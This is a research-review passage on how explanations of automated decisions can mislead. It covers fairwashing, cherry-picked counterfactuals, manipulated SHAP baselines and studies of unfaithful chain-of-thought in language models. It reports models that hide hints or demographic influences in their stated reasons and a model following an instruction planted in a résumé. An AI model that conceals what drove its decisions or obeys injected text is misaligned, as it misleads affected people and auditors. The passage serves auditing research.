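Measuring an explanation's fidelity requires seeing many decisions, but a rejected applicant usually sees only her own. Le Merrer and Trédan (2020), in *Remote explainability faces the bouncer problem*, compare her to someone a bouncer turns away from a club. A bouncer who rejects people for their skin colour will give another reason, such as their white shoes. The person can see that her shoes are white, but not whether he lets in others wearing white shoes.

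Le Merrer and Trédan make assumptions that favour the applicant. She sends her file to a remote service, which must return a decision and an explanation. The explanation must be a complete rule, such as "we reject everyone with these features", and she can check that the rule describes her and fits the decision. They divide features into permitted and prohibited ones. They ignore proxies, although proxies would make discrimination even harder to detect. If a provider can deceive her under these conditions, it could do so more easily with vaguer explanations.

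The provider can do so with what Le Merrer and Trédan call a "public relations attack". It makes the decision with its real model, then builds a second model that uses only permitted features and gives this applicant the same decision. It explains the second model to her. Such a model always exists, because any model that uses only permitted features has an opposite that reverses all its decisions, and one of the two must give her the decision she received. Exactly half of all possible models that use only permitted features would therefore work.

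Many of them would produce useless explanations, such as "we reject you and nobody else". *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) also notes that an explanation can match a model perfectly yet contain no tangible information. But Le Merrer and Trédan show how to get plausible explanations if the model is a decision tree, which sorts people with a series of yes-or-no questions. The provider follows the applicant's path through the tree and removes any questions about prohibited features. In their example, a club admits people in disguise only if they are under 60. It tells an older guest in disguise "we do not let in disguised people" and a younger one "we allow disguised people".

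The older guest cannot detect the lie from her own case, however she examines it, because a club that really banned disguises would also have turned her away and given the same reason.

If the two guests compare notes, they will notice the contradiction. Le Merrer and Trédan define an *incoherent pair* as two files with the same permitted features but different decisions. One such pair proves that the permitted features alone did not determine the decisions. A model that discriminates must produce at least one such pair, because otherwise its decisions would depend only on permitted features.

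In the admissions example, the university could tell our applicant that it rejects candidates with grades below 70 and an essay mark below 60. A majority applicant with the same marks, 68 and 55, scores 50.5 and gets in, so the two files are an incoherent pair. An admitted applicant with 69 and 58 would also contradict the rule, but the university could call the rule an honest approximation with a few exceptions, which would not explain different decisions for identical marks. Truthful counterfactuals would also reveal the deduction, because the grade target would be higher for minority applicants than for majority applicants with the same essay mark.

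This test assumes that the files include everything the model uses. If the model also used interview marks that the applicants never saw, those marks could account for the difference. Le Merrer and Trédan acknowledge that users of services such as social networks may not know which features a provider has.

### How many comparisons it takes

To see how easily someone could find an incoherent pair, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on a dataset of 1,000 German bank customers. They treated employment, age, being a foreigner, and a combined entry for sex and marital status as prohibited features. For customers the networks had not seen, they replaced these entries with those of other customers. Replacing all four changed the prediction in 4.25% of cases on average, and replacing only the entry for sex and marital status changed it in 0.27%.

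At the first of these rates, a person would need to test about 107 pairs for a 99% chance of finding an incoherent one, and at the second about 1,700. Le Merrer and Trédan give 160 pairs for the first rate, but that number gives a 99.9% chance. A provider could prevent such testing by limiting how many files each person may submit.

Severe discrimination is easier to find. With the six-point deduction, anyone the model would admit as a minority applicant would also get in as a majority applicant. For models with this property, Le Merrer and Trédan's calculations imply that the chance of a pair being incoherent equals the drop in the admission rate when the same files are changed from majority to minority. If that change lowered the rate from 50% to 20%, each pair would have a 30% chance of exposing the model, and ten pairs together would have a 97% chance.

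Applicants usually cannot submit a second file with a different ethnicity, so they would have to pool their real files, and few of them will have identical marks. Le Merrer and Trédan also point out that pooling would require people to share private information, such as their savings.

Applicants could instead check whether each explanation correctly predicts what happened to similar people. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculate how many cases this requires. They treat an explanation as a simple rule that applies within a limited region around one person's file. An auditor can estimate the rule's accuracy only from other people whose files fall within that region. If the region covers one applicant in 1,000, a pool of 1,000 applicants will contain only about one such person. Halving the size of the smallest region therefore roughly doubles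 the number of cases needed.

With many features, these regions can become extremely small. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example with d features in which a weighted-sum explanation either is wrong about at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population. With 20 features, that is less than one person in a billion. They designed the example to be difficult and think some explanations of simpler data, with few features, can be audited. Their framework does not cover SHAP.

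Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can never audit explanations. This is consistent with Le Merrer and Trédan's finding about incoherent pairs. Two applicants who happen to form such a pair can prove that an explanation is false, but even a large group may be unable to establish that a provider's explanations are generally accurate. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also stress that accuracy is not enough, because an accurate explanation can mislead in other ways. The rule about the three schools, for example, would pass their test perfectly and still mislead.

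### Auditors who can run the model

An auditor who can run the university's model on files she chooses is in a much better position, because she can change the ethnicity entry and see the effect without relying on any explanation.

*XAudit* (2022) examined how much honest explanations reduce the number of times an auditor has to run a model. In theory, the reduction varied greatly with the type of explanation and could be small in the worst case, but in experiments every type reduced the number significantly. *XAudit* left open what happens when the explanations are incorrect, which is the case that matters most if the auditor distrusts the provider.

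Auditing a whole model is harder than checking one decision, because an auditor can test only a limited number of files. In *Fairness Auditing*, Verma (2026) calculates how large an outcome gap a company could still create after passing such an audit. Larger audits reduce this gap but never eliminate it. Verma assumes a company with unlimited computing power, so the gap a real company could create might be smaller.

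Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg suggest giving auditors the full model or even its training data. They think this could overcome the problem of small regions, but they leave open exactly what access an auditor would need.

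## Demonstrations on datasets: choosing a favourable explanation of an unchanged model

A proof that a misleading explanation exists does not necessarily give a provider a way to find one. Since 2019, researchers have looked for such explanations using public datasets and methods that any organisation with a data scientist could run. They usually train a model, leave it unchanged, and search for an explanation that makes it look fairer than it is or hides its use of a feature such as gender.

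Two datasets appear in many of these experiments. In the Adult census data, from 1994, models predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The COMPAS data, from the news organisation ProPublica, describe several thousand people arrested in Florida in 2013 and 2014, and models predict who would reoffend within two years. Researchers treat a prediction of high income or low risk as a favourable decision. Nobody in the data received an explanation, so the experiments can show that a provider could find a convenient one, at least for small tables of data like these, but not how often real providers do so.

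### Rules that shrink the outcome gap

Aïvodji and colleagues introduced the idea of fairwashing in 2019 and demonstrated it with a program called LaundryML. The program searches for short lists of rules that imitate a model, and it gives each list a penalty:

penalty = (1 − β) × error + β × outcome gap + λ × number of rules

The error equals 1 − fidelity. The provider sets β between 0 and 1, depending on how much it wants to look fair, and λ penalises long lists. With β = 0, the program searches for the best short description of the model and ignores the gap. With β = 0.9, it can add up to nine percentage points of error to reduce the gap by one point.

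LaundryML produces many lists, not just the one with the lowest penalty, and the provider picks the most convenient. Aïvodji and colleagues tried 12 combinations of β and λ on each dataset and generated 50 lists for each combination. They discarded every list that showed more than half of the model's outcome gap, then chose the remaining list with the highest fidelity.

In this scenario, a group of people complain together about unfair decisions and demand one explanation that covers them all. The hidden model is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. On the Adult data, the model's outcome gap between men and women in this group was 0.13, or 13 percentage points. The rules chosen to explain the model had a gap of 0.058 and a fidelity of 0.908. On the COMPAS data, the gap between racial groups was 0.17 for the model and 0.080 for the rules, but the rules' fidelity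 was only 0.748.

The COMPAS rules would make a poor disguise because they contradict the model's decision for one complainant in four. If a few complainants compared the rules with their own results, they would probably notice. Shrinking the gap does not explain most of these errors, because by the lower bound on disagreement, a cut of nine points never requires errors in more than 4.5% of cases. More likely, the errors occur because a short list of rules imitates this random forest crudely, whether or not the provider wants to hide anything.

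Aïvodji and colleagues also checked which features the rules relied on, using FairML, an auditing program that runs a model repeatedly and ranks its inputs by influence. On the Adult data, being male ranked second in the random forest but last in the rules. On the COMPAS data, being white fell from fifth to 13th. An auditor who ran FairML on the random forest itself would still find the influence of gender.

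The same method can produce a separate explanation for each complainant. Aïvodji and colleagues tried this for 2,634 women in the Adult data and 285 black defendants in the COMPAS data. Each had received an unfavourable decision, and the model's outcome gap among people similar to them was more than five points. LaundryML searched for rules that gave the complainant the same decision as the model, and the researchers picked the rules with the smallest gap among similar people. LaundryML found matching rules for 92.9% of the women with β = 0.1 and for all of them with β = 0.9. At β = 0.9, the chosen rules showed no gap for any of the women. For the defendants, it found matching rules in every case at every setting.

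These results are of limited significance because the fidelity test covered only the complainant's own decision. A rule that rejected everyone would pass this test and have a gap of zero. That may be why the success rate rose as the program gave more weight to closing the gap. A woman given such a rule would learn nothing useful about her rejection and would find no sign of discrimination in the rule.

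Preliminary tests suggested that an auditor might catch fairwashing by checking the provider's rules against people the provider had not prepared for. The rules for a whole group of complainants had slightly lower fidelity for people outside the group, as if the program had tailored them to the complainants.

The follow-up study, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that this check would usually fail. It covered four datasets and four types of model, and averaged the results over ten random divisions of the data. The explanations included logistic regressions, which at least halved the models' unfairness while keeping the following levels of fidelity:

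| Dataset | Groups compared | Model's outcome gap | Fidelity after halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Women and men | 16–17 points | Above 92% |
| Bank marketing | Ages 30–60 and other ages | 9–10 points | Above 96% |
| COMPAS | Black and white defendants | 24–28 points | Above 81% |
| Credit card default | Women and men | 2–3 points | Above 90% |

Fidelity was similar whether unfairness was measured by the outcome gap or by any of three other measures. The credit card result is little evidence about concealment, because the models had hardly any outcome gap to hide. COMPAS had the largest gap and again the lowest fidelity. In general, the misleading explanations had only slightly lower fidelity than explanations of the same type that were not designed to hide unfairness, so an auditor could not recognise them by their fidelity.

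The explanations balanced fidelity and apparent fairness about as well for people outside the group of complainants as for those in it. Many of them also worked for other models. In one test on the Adult data, an explanation of a neural network matched 95% of that network's decisions and between 93% and 95% of the decisions of three other types of model. A provider could therefore replace its model and keep using the old explanation. Some explanations did not carry over, but checking for a drop in fidelity after an update would still miss many misleading ones.

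### A justification for either decision

Zhou and Joachims (2023), in *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, studied a provider that defends its decisions with true statements about other people. The provider tells a defendant that people who share certain features with him reoffended significantly more often, or less often, than arrested people in general. The statement is short, it applies to him, and anyone can check it against public records. But unlike a fairwashed list of rules, which must at least imitate the model, the statement need not have anything to do with how the model reached its decision.

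Zhou and Joachims used 4,937 COMPAS records as the public data and another 1,235 as the cases to decide. They tested every combination of up to two features, such as the current charge and the number of earlier convictions, and kept those whose reoffending rate differed significantly from the overall rate. In a second version, they allowed up to three features. They left out age, sex and race because citing these would expose the provider.

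They deliberately did not correct for the number of comparisons. If a provider tests enough groups, some will differ from the average by chance alone, and a defendant who sees one result cannot tell how many other groups the provider tested. But many of the justifications do not depend on chance. A man with several adult convictions and no juvenile record might hear either that people with several convictions reoffend more or that people without a juvenile record reoffend less, and both statements could be true.

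In 846 of the 1,235 cases (68.5%), the provider could call the defendant either high-risk or low-risk and give a suitable, checkable reason for the decision.

Zhou and Joachims then used these justifications to defend four sets of decisions: the real COMPAS predictions, those of an imaginary system that was always right, random decisions, and decisions based on race alone. With up to two features per justification, the provider could defend 91.5% of the COMPAS decisions and 91.7% of the always-correct ones, but also 83.2% of the random decisions and 88.2% of those based on race. A defendant who receives such a justification therefore learns almost nothing about which kind of system produced the decision.

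Defendants could learn more by publishing their cases. If the provider tells one man that he is high-risk because of his charge, other people with the same charge should usually be rated high-risk too. Zhou and Joachims measured what share of the people described by a justification had received the matching decision. The average was 67% for COMPAS, 61% for the racist system and 49% for the random one. The difference between COMPAS and the racist system is small, and short justifications have exceptions even when they are honest. Zhou and Joachims could not find a natural threshold separating honest simplification from deceit.

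The racist system stood out more clearly when Zhou and Joachims allowed the justifications to mention race. With up to three features, its average match rose from 62% to 92%, while the match for each of the other systems rose by less than two points. They still call an increase ambiguous, because every system showed some increase. A model that gave race a smaller role would presumably also show a smaller increase. Auditors can make this comparison using only the case files and decisions, without an explanation from the provider.

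### Changing the criterion for a counterfactual

A counterfactual is harder to make up than a statistic about other people, because it has to be true of the model. But the provider can still choose which true counterfactual to give, and Hinns and colleagues formally define when that choice is cherry-picking.

For a given applicant, the definition starts with every counterfactual that the provider's models and explanation programs can produce. If a program makes random choices, each possible run counts as a separate program. The provider's criterion gives every counterfactual a score, and a fixed rule for breaking ties turns the scores into a strict ranking, with 1 as the best. A reported explanation is cherry-picked if its rank is greater than 1, however close its score is to the best one.

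The definition assumes that the provider settles on a sound criterion before it sees the explanations. Hinns and colleagues use an invented loan application to show what can happen otherwise. A 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000 asks for a loan, and the bank's model rejects her. The bank has five counterfactuals, and the model would approve each of these altered files:

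| | Income | Gender | Employment | Age | Features changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | €25,000 | Woman | Temporary | 30 | – | – |
| e1 | €28,000 | Man | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.044 |
| e2 | €30,000 | Woman | Permanent | 35 | 3 | 1.500 |
| e3 | €26,000 | Woman | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.025 |
| e4 | €35,000 | Man | Temporary | 32 | 3 | 1.470 |
| e5 | €30,000 | Man | Permanent | 35 | 4 | 1.803 |

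If the bank's criterion is to change as few features as possible, e1 is the best explanation. The applicant would learn from it that a man of her age with a temporary job would get the loan with an income only €3,000 higher than hers. The bank would rather not mention gender, so it wants to send e2 or e3. Each of these changes three features, so sending either would be cherry-picking under this criterion.

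The bank can avoid the accusation by announcing that it prefers the counterfactual with the smallest distance from the applicant's file. To calculate the distance, it rescales income and age so that the lowest value in the table becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. A change of gender or employment counts as 1. It then squares the changes, adds them up and takes the square root:

distance of e1 = √(0.3² + 1²) = 1.044

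distance of e3 = √(0.1² + 1² + 0.2²) = 1.025

Now e3 ranks first. The bank can tell the applicant, without mentioning gender, that she needs €1,000 more, a permanent job and one more year of age. Researchers commonly use both criteria, so neither looks suspicious. Hinns and colleagues call this concealment "omittance", because the bank leaves out the criterion it really used.

Even a law that required banks to use the smallest distance would leave them some choice. The distances of e1 and e3 differ by less than 0.02, and which is smaller depends on how the features are scaled. Suppose the bank rescaled the features using all its customers, whose incomes spanned €200,000 and whose ages spanned 50 years. A year of age would then count for more than €3,000 of income, and e1 would again have the smallest distance. The bank could calculate the distances on both scales before deciding which scale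 to call its standard practice.

### Testing cherry-picked counterfactuals

Hinns and colleagues tried a similar deception on the Adult data. Their provider trains a random forest and runs the program DiCE ten times for each person to get ten counterfactuals. The provider then avoids choosing any that change sex, marital status or family relationship. An auditor receives the model, the code and all ten counterfactuals, which is far more than an applicant would get.

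If the provider claims to report the closest counterfactual, the auditor can see that it does not always do so. But if the provider claims to report the counterfactual that changes the fewest features, the auditor finds no discrepancy in the first ten cases. She has to check 100 cases to find eight in which the provider passed over a better explanation. The number of changed features is always a small whole number, so ties are common, and the provider can choose among tied explanations to avoid the sensitive features.

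If eight in 100 cases typically contain a discrepancy, an audit of ten randomly chosen cases has a 43% chance of finding none, and an audit of 36 has a 95% chance of finding at least one. These figures assume that the provider hands over every counterfactual it generated. A provider that ran DiCE 50 times for each person and disclosed only the ten most convenient runs could pass an audit of any size.

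An auditor who does not have the full set of counterfactuals might look for signs of poor quality. A provider that refuses to change certain features would presumably have to change more of the others. Hinns and colleagues tested this by varying the random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. They used 50 seeds for training the model and 50 for generating the counterfactuals. For each seed, they ran DiCE twice, once with every feature allowed to change and once with the sensitive features held fixed, and averaged the number of changed features over the same 500 people.

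In 25 of the 100 pairs, the run with locked features changed fewer features than the unrestricted run. This can happen because this version of DiCE changes one feature at random, then two, and so on, and stops as soon as the decision flips, without looking for the best answer. Locking some features can keep it from trying useless changes. As a result, a provider that hides the role of gender will sometimes appear to give better explanations than an honest one.

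Half of these pairs involve retrained models, so they go beyond choosing an explanation of a single model. But changing the model's seed affected the results less than changing the seed for the counterfactuals, and switching to another version of DiCE affected them most. A provider with one fixed model can therefore still generate many different explanations and choose a favourable one.

### Choosing the reference group

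In the earlier admissions example, ethnicity dropped out of the SHAP explanation when the university compared the applicant only with other minority applicants. The formula for a weighted sum of independent features, which Lundberg and Lee also give, shows how the value depends on the make-up of the reference group. Suppose a university deducts ten points from minority applicants. For one of these applicants, the formula becomes

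SHAP value of ethnicity = −10 × (1 − share of the reference group with her ethnicity)

| Share of the reference group with her ethnicity | SHAP value of ethnicity |
|---|---|
| 0% | −10 |
| 20% | −8 |
| 50% | −5 |
| 100% | 0 |

The model deducts ten points from her score whichever comparison group the university chooses. The points missing from SHAP's explanation are included in the average score from which its calculation starts, not in the contributions of her grades or essay. The deduction lowers that average by two points in a group where 20% of people receive it, and by ten in a group where everyone does. An explanation therefore hides the deduction if it lists the features without the average, or gives the average without saying whose it is.

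Changing the reference group can even reverse the sign of a contribution. *Do not explain without context* (2021) gives an artificial example of a credit score that depends only on wages and savings. Compared with all customers, one customer's wages are the most positive influence on his score. Compared with only the customers who repaid their loans, his wages are the most negative influence. The paper argues that the second comparison is more useful to someone who wants to know how to get credit, because most customers in the example had defaulted, which lowered the overall average. A provider that changes the reference group for its own benefit can often find a similarly respectable reason for doing so.

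A provider can also keep the official definition of the comparison group but choose which people represent it. SHAP software usually works with a sample, because comparing an applicant with everyone in a large dataset takes too long. In *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) imagine an auditor who asks a company why its model favours men. The company supplies a comparison sample of men chosen to make gender appear to matter less.

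This would not work on a plain weighted sum, where switching gender changes everyone's score by the same number of points. In more complex models, the effect of gender can depend on the rest of the person's file, so the company can choose men for whom the effect is small and whose scores resemble those of men in general. The method typically reduced the apparent influence of the sensitive feature by half to nine-tenths, depending on the dataset, and the auditor's statistical tests consistently failed to detect it.

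Sometimes the provider can get a different explanation just by running the software again. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, repeated the calculation for the same model and the same person with different random samples of 100 people. In an example based on German credit data, one run attributed a rejection mainly to the loan's size and duration and the applicant's existing credit. Another run attributed it mainly to the applicant's savings, checking account and credit history, so the two runs had no main factor in common. The model's confidence in its decision was high both times.

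Hwang and colleagues found large changes in ranking across several datasets and types of model. Averaging the size of the changes over all the features can hide these reorderings, because the numbers may move only slightly while the order at the top changes completely. Applicants usually see only the top of the list. Larger samples make the results more stable, according to earlier work that Hwang and colleagues cite, but also more expensive. In one of their own tests, one set of explanations for 9,000 people with samples of 100 already took about 24 hours on a powerful graphics processor. An honest provider might therefore accept an unstable explanation to save money, while a dishonest one could repeat the calculation until ethnicity dropped out of the top three.

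### Grouping ages and ethnicities

Analysts must decide how to record each feature before they calculate SHAP values. They can record age as an exact number or as a range such as "under 50", and they often merge ethnic categories that contain too few people. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) examines how these routine decisions affect explanations, using 2018 American census data to predict people's income and whether they had public health insurance.

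In one example, the model gave a person an unfavourable prediction, and SHAP ranked age as the most important feature, with a value of 0.99. The researchers divided age into 12 equal ranges and replaced each person's age with the median age in their range. They changed nothing else about the person and kept the same model. The value for age fell to 0.37, and age dropped to fifth place.

They also wrote a program that searches for the most helpful boundaries between the age ranges. A provider that wants age to look unimportant can use it to try 300 sets of boundaries and keep the best one. This lowers fidelity, which here means the share of people whose SHAP values still add up to the model's original decision. With only two age ranges, fidelity on the income data was 88.6%, so about one explanation in nine contradicted the decision it was meant to explain. With seven ranges, fidelity rose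 to 94.6%, but it was harder to make age look unimportant.

When the researchers merged the ethnicity categories into two, one for black and white people and one for everyone else, the importance of race in the health insurance predictions fell almost to zero, and fidelity remained at 98%. They suspect that being white was a strong signal for the model and that merging the categories diluted it. In the merged data, a black applicant is in the same category as the white people in the reference group, so SHAP measures no difference in ethnicity between them.

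In other experiments in the same paper, the researchers retrained the model each time they changed how they recorded a feature. The rank of age then moved by as much as 20 places for some people, but this figure combines changes in the model with changes in the explanation. It is better evidence of how much an analyst's early decisions can matter than of what a provider could do with a finished model.

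Hwang and colleagues assume that the auditor can calculate SHAP values for anyone in the dataset but receives the data after the company has grouped it. She can reproduce the company's values. To find out that age or race had looked more important before the grouping, she would need the original records and would have to know that the company could have grouped them differently.

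## Tests of language models that explain their own decisions

SHAP values can mislead, but they are calculated by running the model on altered files, so they depend on how it behaves. A language model's written reasons are more text from the same model, generated one word after another like any other text. Nothing in that process ensures that the reasons match what produced the decision. A model that rejects an applicant can write "her essay lacks focus" whether or not the essay affected the decision.

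*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) notes that people tend to find a language model's reasons convincing, but that it is unclear whether those reasons are faithful. A model can write its reasons after the decision, or before it as a *chain of thought*, the step-by-step working that leads up to an answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can give different answers and explanations when given the same input twice. A provider could therefore rerun the model until it produced a convenient explanation, as with counterfactual programs.

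### Changing one factor

Researchers usually test written reasons with pairs of files:

1. They make two versions of a file that differ in one factor, such as a name that suggests the applicant's ethnicity.
2. They ask the model for a decision and its reasons on each version.
3. They pick out the pairs in which the decision changed.
4. They count how many of those pairs come with reasons that cite the factor.

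Suppose a university gives a model two versions of each of 1,000 application files, identical except that the applicant belongs to the ethnic majority in one and a minority in the other. The model makes the same decision on both versions of 900 files. It admits only the majority version of 70 files and only the minority version of 30. The majority's admission rate is therefore (70 − 30) / 1,000 = 4 percentage points higher, which measures the influence of ethnicity. If the model cites ethnicity in its reasons for 12 of the 100 files where the decisions differ, the disclosure rate is 12%.

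A fairly harmless model can have a low disclosure rate. If another model changes its decision in only 10 pairs and never cites ethnicity, its disclosure rate is 0%, but it leaves at most 10 changed decisions unexplained, compared with 88 for the first model.

Some of the decisions may have changed by chance, because a model can decide differently when given an identical file twice. If the 30 pairs that favoured the minority version were accidents, about 30 of the other 70 probably were too. Ethnicity would then have changed only about 40 decisions, and a perfectly faithful model would cite it in about 40 of the 100 pairs. Twelve is still too few, but the model omits ethnicity less often than the 12% figure implies. Running the model repeatedly on the same file would show how many changes to expect by chance. *From Plausible to Actionable* warns against treating a single run as definitive.

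### Planted hints

In early tests, researchers planted a hint and looked for it in the model's explanation. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint toward one of the answers (described in Young's *Lie to Me*, 2026). The hint could be an expert's supposed opinion or a pattern in the position of the correct answers to earlier questions. It influenced the models' answers, but their chains of thought did not mention it. The study also included questions that invited social stereotypes, and the models justified stereotyped answers on other grounds.

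In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied models trained to reason at length before they answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that included it. In a further experiment, models learned through training to exploit hints more often, but they mentioned doing so in under 2% of cases.

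Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Five of the six kinds added a sentence or a label to the question, such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is B". These five changed the answer to the hinted one in 10,276 of 29,880 runs (34%). The chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the changed answers. It did not in the remaining 3,115, which were about a tenth of all runs with these hints.

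DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate was 74.8% in this study, nearly twice the earlier figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgment. Classifying the same 10,276 answers a second way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%, so disclosure rates from different studies are hard to compare.

An applicant would normally see the model's final answer, not its chain of thought. A keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. The search is crude, and the prompt asked the model only to select one answer, so a short reply could omit the hint without any attempt to hide it. Still, a provider that forwards only the final answer may withhold an influence mentioned in the chain of thought.

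Planted hints have become less useful for testing newer models. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4, which reports that the model used such hints much less often than its predecessors, and sometimes hardly at all. According to the post's title, however, these tests still mostly work. A model that ignores a planted hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, might still be influenced by a name on a résumé.

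### Race and gender in hiring

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested models that screened résumés with names or other signals of race and gender. With a simple prompt and an instruction not to discriminate, the models treated the groups almost equally. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of Meta's company culture, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of black and female candidates. In the three leading commercial models, asking for reasoning before the decision removed the racial gap, but it came back when the prompt told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

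The researchers then checked the stated reasons in the conditions where a gap existed. Neither a keyword search nor a review by GPT-4o found any that mentioned race or gender. They also looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet had changed its decision when the demographic signal changed. Its interview rate was 10 to 11 percentage points higher for black and female candidates, but its reasoning on these résumés never mentioned race or gender.

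A college on a résumé can serve as a proxy for race. The researchers took résumés without names and added membership of an alumni network from either a historically black college, such as Morehouse, or a mostly white one, such as Emory. Several models favoured the candidates from the historically black colleges. The models had probably inferred race from the college and were not just reacting to its prestige or location, because the gap shrank when the researchers neutralised a pattern in the models' internal activity that they had linked to race using other data.

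Later studies show that the direction of such effects depends on the model and the task. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name was typically black or white. The oldest model, GPT-3.5, favoured white names, while the models released from 2024 onward favoured black names or showed no clear preference. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, while most later models favoured women.

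Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) found in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* that small models rated women lower for jobs advertised with words such as "competitive" and "decisive". Phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of candidates who were not white. The researchers stated each candidate's gender or ethnicity outright, which real applications rarely do.

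A model can also favour different groups in different parts of the same hiring process. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026), which tested older models, found that women were more likely to get the job but that most of the models offered them less money. Asking the models for reasons did not reliably reduce the bias, although it made them up to 40% less likely to hire anyone. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) also found lower salary estimates for women. The study described men and women with different phrases as well as different names, and the phrases accounted for part of the gap.

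Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, found little or no bias from names, including Indian surnames associated with caste, but the models' decisions often diverged from their stated justifications. Some of these inconsistencies involved other hidden influences, such as an instruction to the model that a candidate had embedded in a résumé, or a request from a recruiter without the authority to make exceptions. When the model followed such an instruction, its decision, its assessment of the candidate's qualifications and its stated reasons could contradict one another.

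Only some of these studies can tell us anything about explanations, because several measured bias alone:

| Study | Models | Sample | Size and direction of the effect | Examination of stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and Marks | Leading commercial models and four open ones | 111 résumés from information technology, plus shorter scenarios | Up to 12 points in interview rates, favouring black and female candidates | Yes, with no mention of race or gender |
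| Gao and colleagues | 14 | 24,024 pairs for race, 48,048 for gender | Race: from 2.1 points for white names to 3.0 for black names. Gender: from 1.9 points for men to 5.8 for women | None, since models answered "yes" or "no" |
| Kitahara and Yamaguchi | Six small open models | 40 advertisements for gender, 20 pairs for race | Lower scores for women (effect size 0.31) and for candidates who were not white (0.65–0.76), on a scale where 1 is the maximum | None, scores only |
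| Gerszberg and colleagues | Seven older models | 120 résumés | Women 14% more likely to be hired, but usually offered less pay | Tested as a remedy for bias, not for disclosure |
| Keita and colleagues | Five | 2,484 résumés in 12 versions each | Salary estimates 1.0–2.8% higher for men | For tone, such as warmth, not for disclosure |
| Roy and colleagues | Four | 210 résumés for 14 jobs | Little or no effect of names | For consistency with the decision and the résumé |

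### Searching for factors that models do not mention

Testing only for race and gender misses influences that nobody thought to look for. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search. A language model reads 30 sample files and proposes factors that might sway a decision, such as religion or the formality of the writing. For each factor, it then writes two versions of many more files, varying that factor. A statistical test checks whether the decisions shift more in one direction than chance would explain, with a stricter threshold because the program tests so many factors. Another model reads the reasoning in the pairs where the decision changed. If the reasoning cites the factor in at most 30% of these pairs, the program reports an "unverbalized bias".

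Arcuschin and colleagues applied this method to seven models on hiring, lending and university admissions. They found 52 such influences, which shifted acceptance rates by 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points, with an average of 3.4. Every gender effect favoured women, and every racial or ethnic effect favoured the minority. They also found influences that studies of race and gender would have missed. Two versions of Google's Gemma 3 preferred loan applications in formal language, and QwQ-32B preferred job candidates who spoke Spanish, although the advertisement did not ask for it.

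In one pair from the admissions test, Christopher Taylor and Christina Taylor have the same perfect grade average, the same score of 1130 on the SAT entrance exam, and the same computer science club and lawn care business. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejects Christopher, calling his score a "significant hurdle". It admits Christina, citing her "truly impressive" entrepreneurial spirit and stating that the SAT might not fully reflect her potential. The explanation for Christopher's rejection is accurate about his score, but he could not learn from it that the model had discounted the same score for another applicant.

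In a loan application, Claude Sonnet 4 treated an income of $156,564 as a sign of possible fraud when the applicant was a white janitor and as a "strong income level" when the janitor was black. The model approved loans six points more often when the application specified a minority ethnicity, but it cited ethnicity in its reasoning in only 1.7% of the responses where the decision changed.

Single pairs like these can illustrate an influence but not prove it, because each version received only one response and the decision could have changed by chance. The evidence for an influence is that, across hundreds or thousands of pairs, more decisions changed in one direction than in the other. Typically, the decision changed in 5% to 20% of pairs. If it changed in 100 of 1,000 pairs and the effect was 3.4 percentage points, 67 would have changed in one direction and 33 in the other, so the factor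 might not have influenced many of the decisions whose explanations did not cite it. The count of 52 also includes overlapping results, because the program treated a change of pronouns and a change of first name as separate factors. For 17 of the 52, the 95% confidence interval included zero. The method used to calculate these intervals treats the two versions as independent samples, which makes it less sensitive than the paired test.

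The researchers told a model to favour certain applicants and either to state this preference or to keep it out of its reasoning. The program detected 85% of the secret preferences and never flagged an open one as secret. This does not establish how well such tests would work for an auditor facing an uncooperative provider.

Grok 4.1 Fast disclosed far more than the other models. It mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1, for instance by noting that an applicant named Shanice was probably from an underrepresented minority. In admissions it sometimes counted this in the applicant's favour, but in lending it called such details "irrelevant to financial underwriting". The program's definition counts such a dismissal as disclosure, even though it would mislead the applicant more than silence if ethnicity did affect the decision. The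 definition can also undercount disclosure, because the program may not recognise a proxy, such as membership of a particular society, as a reference to ethnicity.

### When explanations are informative

The same study found that models cited many of the factors that changed their decisions, including how far away a candidate lived and whether she had international experience. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) provide broader evidence that written reasons contain real information. They argue that a faithful explanation should help a reader predict what the model will do in similar cases.

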